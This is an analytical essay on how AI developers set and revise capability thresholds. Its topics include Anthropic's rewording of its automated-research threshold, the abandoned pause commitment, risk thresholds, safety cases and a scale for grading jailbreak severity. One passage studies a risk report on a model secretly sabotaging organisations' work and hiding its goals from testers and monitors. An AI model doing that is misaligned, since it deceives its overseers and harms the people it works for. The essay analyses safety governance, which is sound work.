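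Anthropic has instead tried goals it calls "ambitious but achievable". Karnofsky compares this to a runner who goes faster when aiming for a personal best than for a world record. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met this goal in October, almost three months early. This is some evidence for Karnofsky's view, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result. A company that mainly wants to avoid embarrassment can also choose goals it already expects to meet.

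### Would it help to specify the tests in advance?

Scientists have tried to limit their own discretion by preregistering studies, which means publishing the hypothesis and planned analysis before seeing the data. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results.

Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology articles and 71 registered reports. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary articles but only 44% of the registered reports. Bias probably does not account for the whole gap, because many of the registered reports were attempts to replicate earlier findings, and the researchers may have chosen doubtful ones.

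Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) found a similar drop in large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, 2 of 25 did. Better existing treatments may also have made further improvement harder to show.

Registering a plan doesn't ensure that anyone enforces it, though. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 had misreported their planned outcomes badly enough to need a correction. They wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Registration let outsiders find the discrepancies but gave them no power to make anyone fix them.

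Anthropic's first policy resembled a preregistration because it named tests in advance. The company gave this up in 2024, partly because such tests could miss new risks. That is a bigger problem for a developer than for a medical researcher, because the question in a drug trial stays the same while patients enrol, whereas a test chosen this year may be useless for next year's model. A developer could still fix its tests and analysis shortly before each model is ready. This would let it respond to new risks but prevent it from choosing an analysis after seeing the results.

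Unlike a plan alone, a registered report also frees researchers from needing a significant result to get published, because the journal has already accepted the study. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite similarly made it easier for the company to admit a crossing. But journals can remove the reward for significance without harming the public, whereas the burdens of crossing a capability threshold include the safeguards that the threshold exists to trigger. A company that makes crossings easier to admit by requiring less of itself may report more honestly but provide less protection.

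### Rewording the threshold for automated research

Anthropic's thresholds for automated research show how hard it is to tell whether a developer has changed a threshold because it learned something or because a model was close to crossing it. Until February 2026 the company had two such thresholds. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Two weeks after finding, with some difficulty, that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of this, Anthropic adopted a new policy that dropped the lower threshold and kept only a version of the higher one, set at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. As GovAI points out, the company also dropped its promise that, once a model crossed the lower threshold, it would make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

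In April Anthropic clarified that the threshold referred to the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. In July it excluded AI tools that only offset a slowdown from other causes. All three changes made the threshold harder to reach, and Anthropic made them while its models were getting closer to it.

The April clarification mattered a great deal because Anthropic would have been far past the threshold if it measured staff productivity, while under the reading Anthropic adopted, whether it had crossed the threshold was a close call. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October, staff estimated that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR, which investigated the company for over two months, regarded the polls as very loose evidence. Most of its team thought Anthropic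 was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

The changes may still reflect learning. Anthropic announced each one, and it made the April change after readers pointed out the ambiguity. The July change fits the threshold's purpose of catching a runaway acceleration. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company honestly trying to define a new danger might well make the same series of revisions.

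A rule from medical trials helps separate the two readings. Researchers may amend a trial's plan for good reasons, but they are supposed to do so before they know which patients got which treatment, so that the results cannot influence the change. The February change does badly by this standard because Anthropic had just found that it could barely rule out having crossed the threshold it removed. The April and July changes are less clear, because staff could see progress accelerating but may not have known whether their models would meet the new wording.

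### A result of 1.97

In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less definite in a private version. Its best estimate there was slightly under two, and it suspected this was too high but acknowledged that the true figure might exceed two. METR read the private version and calculated that one of the main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

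A journal article that reports a p-value of 0.051 only as "not significant" misleads readers in the same way, but the uncertainty here was much larger. METR's main analysis found that benchmark scores had been rising since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. An honest estimate could easily come out at 1.97, so that figure doesn't prove that Anthropic steered its estimate to the safe side of the line.

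In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had been harsher about Anthropic's previous report, finding in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

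Readers could not check much of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

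On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based the finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, Anthropic had stated that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling the company expects as well as one it has observed.

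This is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic reworded the threshold so that it would never have to admit a crossing. It also fits Karnofsky's prediction that honesty would be easier once a crossing no longer implied a pause. But METR's assessment may have forced the disclosure, and investors can sue over a prospectus that leaves out important facts. Some investors may even have welcomed the news that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. One case is not enough to determine which of these incentives mattered most.

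### The dispute over the pause commitment

Before the February 2026 rewrite of its policy, Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at acceptable levels. GovAI and many others took this to mean the company would pause if the safeguards were not ready. The rewrite removed that language.

Oliver Habryka, who runs a nonprofit that supports work on AI risk, objected that Anthropic had led people to rely on the commitment. He recalled its employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. He argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time, and that if the promise depended on what competitors did, Anthropic should have stated that clearly in the policy.

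Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, was one of the employees who had defended the old policy. He replied to Habryka that he had claimed only that the policy was clear about when Anthropic would pause, not that it would never change. He had expected such policies to work mainly by turning into regulation. Since he now thought that very unlikely, he agreed that people should put less faith in them. Habryka answered that the policy had not been clear even about when Anthropic would pause, because pausing ultimately depended on whether the company's leaders still thought it was a good idea.

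The writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. He still considered the change a broken promise that would make people less willing to trust AI companies' commitments. He suggested that Anthropic describe itself as "intending" to do things rather than as committed to them.

Anthropic's defenders can point to the escape clause, which made the promise conditional for most of the time it was in force. According to GovAI, the 2023 version applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The 2024 version was much broader, covering any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But, as Mowshowitz objected, the old clause let Anthropic follow a reckless competitor past a threshold, whereas the new policy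 can let it go first.

Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was partly to blame for the impression that it had bound itself, but he denied that a voluntary pause by one company had ever been a core goal. His 2024 paper partly supports him, because in it he warned that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low and recommended escape clauses. But the paper also defines an if-then commitment as including a promise to delay development if needed, so Habryka's interpretation was natural.

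Karnofsky argued mainly from consequences. He thought that if Anthropic paused alone, some competitors would see an opportunity rather than a warning. Pausing while the evidence of danger was still ambiguous would also make the company look alarmist and make it harder to raise the alarm later. He also wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this.

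Later events make that prediction look too strong. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August, and Anthropic announced its own delay in November. Neither clearly refutes it, because the Hugging Face break-in contributed to OpenAI's decision and Anthropic's may not have depended on a threshold. But both companies accepted a delay without first getting their competitors to do the same. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost, though he did not say how long the pause would have to be.

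Anthropic has kept some conditional promises to delay. It must hold back a "highly capable" model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and its own are worse. The threshold for automated research is meant to match the definition of "highly capable", so the November finding may mean that the first of these conditions is close to applying. Anthropic would still need clear evidence about its competitors' unreleased models, which those companies have strong reasons to keep secret.

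GovAI was rather negative about Anthropic's policy rewrite at first but became more positive. It thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But it doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and it preferred an open change to a promise the company would break or explain away. It also valued the new Risk Reports, which cover some models the company uses only internally.

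This verdict depends heavily on the assumption that Anthropic would not have kept its promise. A company is more likely to keep a promise if it would suffer for breaking it, and it suffers less if everyone already agrees that the promise was unrealistic. GovAI may be right about what Anthropic would have done, but its argument would excuse almost any company that abandoned a commitment early enough.

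### Was it ever a commitment?

Schelling described commitment as a way to gain an advantage by giving up options. If an army burns the bridge behind it, an enemy that sees this knows the army cannot retreat. By that standard, Anthropic never committed itself to pausing, because it always kept the power to rewrite its policy.

Most promises are weaker than a burnt bridge, but people still rely on them. Someone who promises to help a friend move house can back out, but doing so strains the friendship. Anthropic's promise worked similarly. Karnofsky spent about a year pushing for the rewrite, and when it came, the company lost the trust of people such as Habryka. The old policy therefore made it harder to go ahead without adequate safeguards, but these deterrents were too weak to keep the policy in place until the company faced that choice.

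A promise that relies on reputation is weakest when a company has the most to lose by keeping it, and a company that pauses frontier development could lose its lead. Amodei wrote in November that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on developers being "willing (or required)" to hold it back if they see signs of trouble. Anthropic can state its willingness in a policy, but a requirement has to come from someone who can refuse to let the company change it. California's law lets a developer replace its framework with a weaker one if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so the law does not create that kind of requirement.

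## What could replace or supplement a single cutoff?

A developer with a cutoff of 23 successes out of 50 treats a model that scores 22 very differently from one that scores 23, but treats scores of 23 and 50 the same. It could instead set a limit on risk, divide the scale into more than two bands, replace the score with an argument, or respond more gradually. Each option has drawbacks, and most reintroduce a yes-or-no cutoff at some point.

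### Limiting the risk instead of the ability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes two ways to use a risk threshold, a limit on the probability and severity of harm. A developer can estimate a model's risk and add safeguards until the estimate falls below the limit, as companies in many other industries do. The developer can also use the limit to decide where to set its capability thresholds.

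Suppose a developer decides that no model may add more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people. It estimates that novices make one serious attempt a year, and that one successful attempt in ten would kill that many. A model that raised the success rate by 0.1 percentage points would reach that limit, because 1 × 0.001 × 0.1 is 1 in 10,000. The developer should therefore set the capability threshold at an increase of 0.1 percentage points.

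This method ties each threshold to an amount of harm, which OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks and weapons do only loosely. It also lets a company hold different dangers to the same standard. Koessler and colleagues add that, like other thresholds set in advance, it makes a bad result harder to excuse afterwards.

The answer depends on numbers nobody knows. If novices make one serious attempt a century instead of one a year, the capability threshold rises from 0.1 points to 10. A laboratory trial with about 110 people in each group could rule out an increase of 10 points, but ruling out an increase of 0.1 points would take about a million in each group.

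Convention also affects the limits. Many regulators accept a 1 in a million yearly risk of death for an individual, perhaps because they copied one another, as journals and universities did with the 0.05 significance threshold. They agree much less about large accidents. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

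Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until risk estimates improve. A company that exceeded a threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run another set of tests.

### Should developers publish numbers they cannot trust?

Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, think developers should give numbers anyway. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, they reviewed five companies' frameworks as they stood in early 2025 and found that none stated how much remaining risk the company would accept or how it would estimate that risk.

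Collman and colleagues want each developer to estimate the chance that it will fail to anticipate a dangerous ability, fail to detect one, or lack an adequate safeguard. The total should include an allowance for dangers that nobody has thought of. Anthropic, for example, had left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the ability well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a lack of understanding doesn't justify the omission, though a well-supported claim that the risk was below some percentage would.

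Koessler and colleagues explain why such estimates are unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. A company can also exploit the uncertainty to produce a low figure. Collman and colleagues accept that people would call the numbers wrong, but see this as part of the reason for giving them. Outsiders can criticize a stated probability, and a developer that understands little can say so by giving a wide range.

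The history of the space shuttle supports both sides. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of *Challenger*, found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Two shuttles were lost in 135 flights, so the managers' estimate was more than a thousand times too low. But Feynman could expose the disagreement because both groups had given numbers.

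A company that can release a model only if an estimate stays under 1% has a strong incentive to arrive at 0.9%. That incentive is weaker when the estimate is one of several things its executives and critics consider. For now, publishing the estimate is easier to defend than making the release depend on it. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) goes further, recommending that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. This would make the company's limits clearer, but a hard cutoff based on such uncertain estimates would look more precise than it is.

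### Three regions instead of two

British safety regulators divide risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. For the nuclear industry, the boundaries are yearly risks of death of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. An operator must reduce any risk above the upper boundary, whatever the plant's benefits. Regulators do not normally require further reductions below the lower boundary. The operator must make a tolerable risk, between the two boundaries, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

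Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 50,000. A new £1 million valve would halve that risk for 20 years, saving 0.2 lives on average. If the regulator values a life at £2 million, the benefit is £400,000, so the valve would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But a regulator that calls a cost grossly disproportionate only when it is over three times the benefit would require the valve, because the limit would be £1.2 million.

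An operator in the tolerable region therefore cannot treat that result as a pass. Its duty to reduce risk also shrinks as the risk falls, because each measure prevents less harm and fewer are worth their cost. As a result, crossing the lower boundary changes little. The upper boundary is still a sharp cutoff, because an operator just above it may have to shut down while one just below it may continue.

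Koessler and colleagues report complaints that the approach is vague, encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation. AI models are also hard to place in the right region, because an honest estimate of a model's risk might run from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000, which covers all three regions. A rule based on these regions would have to state which end of the range to use.

### Arguments instead of scores

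With a safety case, the decision does not depend on any single number. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. Britain, for example, began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

The developer starts with a main claim, for example that releasing a model to the public will not significantly help people make biological weapons. It divides this into smaller claims about what the model can do, what the filters block and how quickly staff would notice misuse, and supports each with evidence. A test score is one piece of evidence among several, and a reader can see how much of the argument depends on it. This addresses McShane and colleagues' complaint that researchers let one number decide whether anything else matters.

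The method does not transfer easily to AI. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers first separate the system from its environment and specify the conditions in which people will use it. They usually consider harm from intended use, not from deliberate attacks. A general-purpose model has no short list of such conditions, and many of the harms developers worry about come from deliberate misuse.

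A safety case also ends in a yes-or-no judgment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system "does not pose unacceptable risk", so someone still has to decide which risks are unacceptable and whether the argument is good enough.

People under pressure can also write a safety case for a conclusion they already believe. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that those responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left about 40% of the identified hazards "open". He concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

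### How one risk report weighed its evidence

Anthropic's Risk Reports work much like safety cases. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might, without being asked, sabotage the work of organizations using it and so contribute to a later catastrophe.

Anthropic relied on several judgments, rather than a test score, to settle this question. It was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals, and also that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. Anthropic did not think these two points were enough, so it also examined particular routes to harm, such as tampering with safety research, and the obstacles to each. It concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, though not with every argument.

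Several moderate arguments can together support a strong conclusion, as a simple example (not Anthropic's) shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous goals, a 10% chance that a model with such goals could carry out serious sabotage, and a 10% chance that the developer's safeguards would then fail to stop it. The combined risk is 1 in 1,000.

But a model that is good at hiding its goals from testers may also be good at sabotage and at evading monitors. If the second and third probabilities are 50% for any model that has dangerous goals, the combined risk is 2.5%, or 25 times the original 0.1%. Reviewers therefore need to check whether one mistake could undermine several arguments at once. They could not do this if Anthropic had published only the words "very low".

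### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Most AI safety cases concern a model's release. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should also have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because the unpredictable abilities of new models make it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

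Under the procedure 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the training team has to explain how it trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. Another employee then writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the team's argument and assessing the risk separately, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the training run.

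If three reviewers each had a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw and judged independently, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. OpenAI's leaders read the same documents and work for the same company, so their judgments are probably less independent. Even so, the veto gives them more power over training than the Safety Advisory Group has over release, because the group can only make recommendations.

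OpenAI combined this judgment with a fixed rule that pauses a training run automatically if staff don't acknowledge a high-priority safety alert within a set time. This is a single cutoff, but it applies to response time, which can be measured directly. OpenAI also wants to be ready to pause every affected run if someone finds a problem that invalidates the safety case, such as a new security flaw. The company was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

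### Releasing a model by degrees

A developer can also make its response more gradual. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes over nine months, looking for signs of misuse before publishing each larger one.

Staged release lets a developer learn from real use before everyone has access. But a first stage without serious harm may show very little about the risk of wider release. Suppose 1,000 people use a model for a month and none does serious harm with it. At 95% confidence, this rules out a rate of harmful users above about 0.3%. The rate could still be 0.2%, which would mean 2,000 people doing serious harm among a million users. If the developer vetted the first 1,000 users, the result is even less informative, because the people most likely to misuse the model were probably not among them.

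Vetting has a different purpose when the same ability helps both attackers and defenders, as with Astra's strongest cyber functions. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a brief period in which AI can help them find and fix weaknesses before attackers can easily get similar tools. Vetting lets defenders have access during that period, while a single release date would give both sides the tools at the same time. The developer still has to accept or reject each applicant, and small organizations may find it harder to prove who they are.

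Developers can also grade what they allow each user to do. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to its model Claude Fable 5 into four categories. Its filters are supposed to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. They also block high-risk work, such as testing a company's defences by breaking in, until Anthropic can better restrict such work to trustworthy users. Anthropic allows many lower-risk requests and does not intend to block harmless ones, such as fixing simple bugs.

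The filter still has to allow or block each request, and it will sometimes make mistakes. Anthropic therefore leaves a safety margin, blocking a large share of lower-risk requests to catch more of the dangerous ones. It can widen the margin as risk rises, and it set a wider one for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. The margin also blocks more harmless requests from legitimate users.

### Rating jailbreaks by severity

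Developers need a similar way to grade failures of their safeguards. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he complains that when his staff report a jailbreak, developers listen but dispute its severity and do not promise to act on it. A pass-fail standard would not help much, because testers can often find some way around a filter, and many of these jailbreaks matter little.

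In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a scale for rating the severity of AI jailbreaks. Ratings depend on how much ability an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). The Forum modelled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10.

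Anthropic, a member of the Forum, has published a detailed draft of a scale of this kind. It has five levels, from "informational" to "critical", and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on how much ability the attacker gains, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could discover it. They add the scores to get a provisional level. If an attacker gains no ability, the jailbreak gets the lowest level regardless of the other factors.

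Anthropic measures how much a jailbreak adds to what other available tools can do, so the same jailbreak can become less severe over time. Help in finding an unknown software flaw may be very dangerous, but it adds nothing once every standard scanner can find that flaw.

Adding scores can also hide a serious risk. A jailbreak that works for only one task and is hard to discover would lose points for both reasons, even if it exposed a critical flaw in software that millions of people use. Anthropic therefore lets assessors raise the provisional level but not lower it.

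A severity scale can bring back a cutoff once someone ties an action to a score. In the payment-card industry, for example, an online shop generally fails its security scan if the scan finds a flaw with a CVSS score of 4.0 or more, so a shop whose worst flaw scores 3.9 passes. The scores are still more useful than a bare "fail", because the shop's staff know to fix a flaw rated 9.8 before one rated 4.1.

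### One borderline model under three rules

The earlier model that scored 22 on the 50-task test, one short of the cutoff, had about a 1% chance of being dangerous.

A developer using a three-band rule must first choose the bands. In the earlier table, the cutoff falls from 25 to 20 as the possible loss rises from 20 to 1,000 times the cost of full safeguards. People whose estimates of the loss are in that range would disagree only about scores from 20 to 24, so the developer makes those its undecided band. The purely statistical undecided zone, from 19 to 31, would be a poor choice because a model that scores 31 has about a 94% chance of being dangerous.

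For a safety case, the developer would present the score alongside everything else it knows.

| Method | What the developer reports | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Single cutoff | Below the threshold | Release the model without extra safeguards |
| Three bands | Undecided, with a score of 22 and about a 1% chance of danger | Release it with partial safeguards and finish more tests within 60 days |
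| Safety case | An argument that filters and monitoring would limit the harm even if the score understates the model's ability | Release it under the conditions in the argument if reviewers accept them, and otherwise hold it back |

If the possible loss is 100C and partial safeguards again give half the protection for a quarter of the full cost C, the expected total cost is about 0.74C with partial safeguards, 0.97C with none and C with full safeguards. The three-band rule gives the best result here because it requires partial safeguards.

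Suppose better prompts raise the model's score to 23. Under the single cutoff, the developer must go from no safeguards to full ones, while under the three-band rule it keeps partial safeguards. But the chance of danger is now 2.1%, so partial safeguards have an expected cost of 1.3C, compared with C for full ones. Reviewers of the safety case may already have allowed for better prompts, or they may reject the case and hold the model back, and two honest panels could easily disagree about whether to accept it.

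### Making graded judgments enforceable

Graded judgments are hard for outsiders to enforce. A regulator can show that a model scored 24 when the limit was 23, but would struggle to show that a developer's argument was not "strong". The difficulty matters more as governments write safety frameworks into law. Stelling and colleagues note that new legislation increasingly treats these frameworks as a way to hold companies accountable.

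Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to proposals that companies halt development until outside auditors accept their safety cases. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments. Those judgments could favour some companies over others, and auditors under heavy pressure to let development continue might approve dangerous models.

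Westover prefers cruder rules for now, such as forbidding companies from using a model for AI research until it is six months old, or limiting the computing power they use for that research. These rules have the usual faults of a single cutoff, since a model does not become safe when it turns six months old. But an inspector could check a model's age without judging an argument about what it might do, and the rule would slow development before a dangerous model was ready for release.

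If developers decide in advance how to respond to each band of scores, they can keep some of the benefit of a single cutoff and still use graded evidence. They would publish the score, its uncertainty and their other evidence, but the band would determine the minimum safeguards. An inspector could then check whether a model in the undecided band had those safeguards, even if nobody could prove whether the model was dangerous.

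A framework needs to specify an action for models in the undecided band, or a company will treat them as passing or failing, whichever is more convenient. One option is to keep testing, as in Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s. After each observation, the tester accepts one hypothesis, accepts the other, or continues testing. Suppose a developer wants to distinguish models that succeed at 40% of tasks from models that succeed at 60%, and stops when the numbers of successes and failures differ by eight. The developer will be wrong about 4% of the time and need about 37 tasks on average. A fixed-length test would need about 76 tasks for the same accuracy.

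More testing will not settle every case, as OpenAI's 14 months of precautionary biology ratings show. The rule should require partial safeguards during testing and set a deadline. A model still in the undecided band at the deadline should move to the stricter band, because otherwise a company could avoid full safeguards by testing slowly.

Anthropic's severity scale suggests a way to leave room for judgment. If executives could add to the minimum safeguards but not remove any of them, they could respond to a danger that the tests had missed, but could not weaken the minimum under commercial pressure. They would sometimes have to keep safeguards that they had good reason to think unnecessary.

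Companies would still be tempted to influence the scores, but they would gain less from it. With a single cutoff, getting a model just under the line saves the full cost of safeguards, C. With the partial safeguards in the example, moving a model from the top band to the middle saves 0.75C, and moving it from the middle to the bottom saves 0.25C.

A company that sets its own bands can also change them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would instead have federal agencies define hazard levels for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and specify the safeguards for each level, as they already do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Independent examiners working inside the companies would check the safeguards. The examiners would still have to judge which level a model belonged to, but a company that disliked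 the result could not change the levels.
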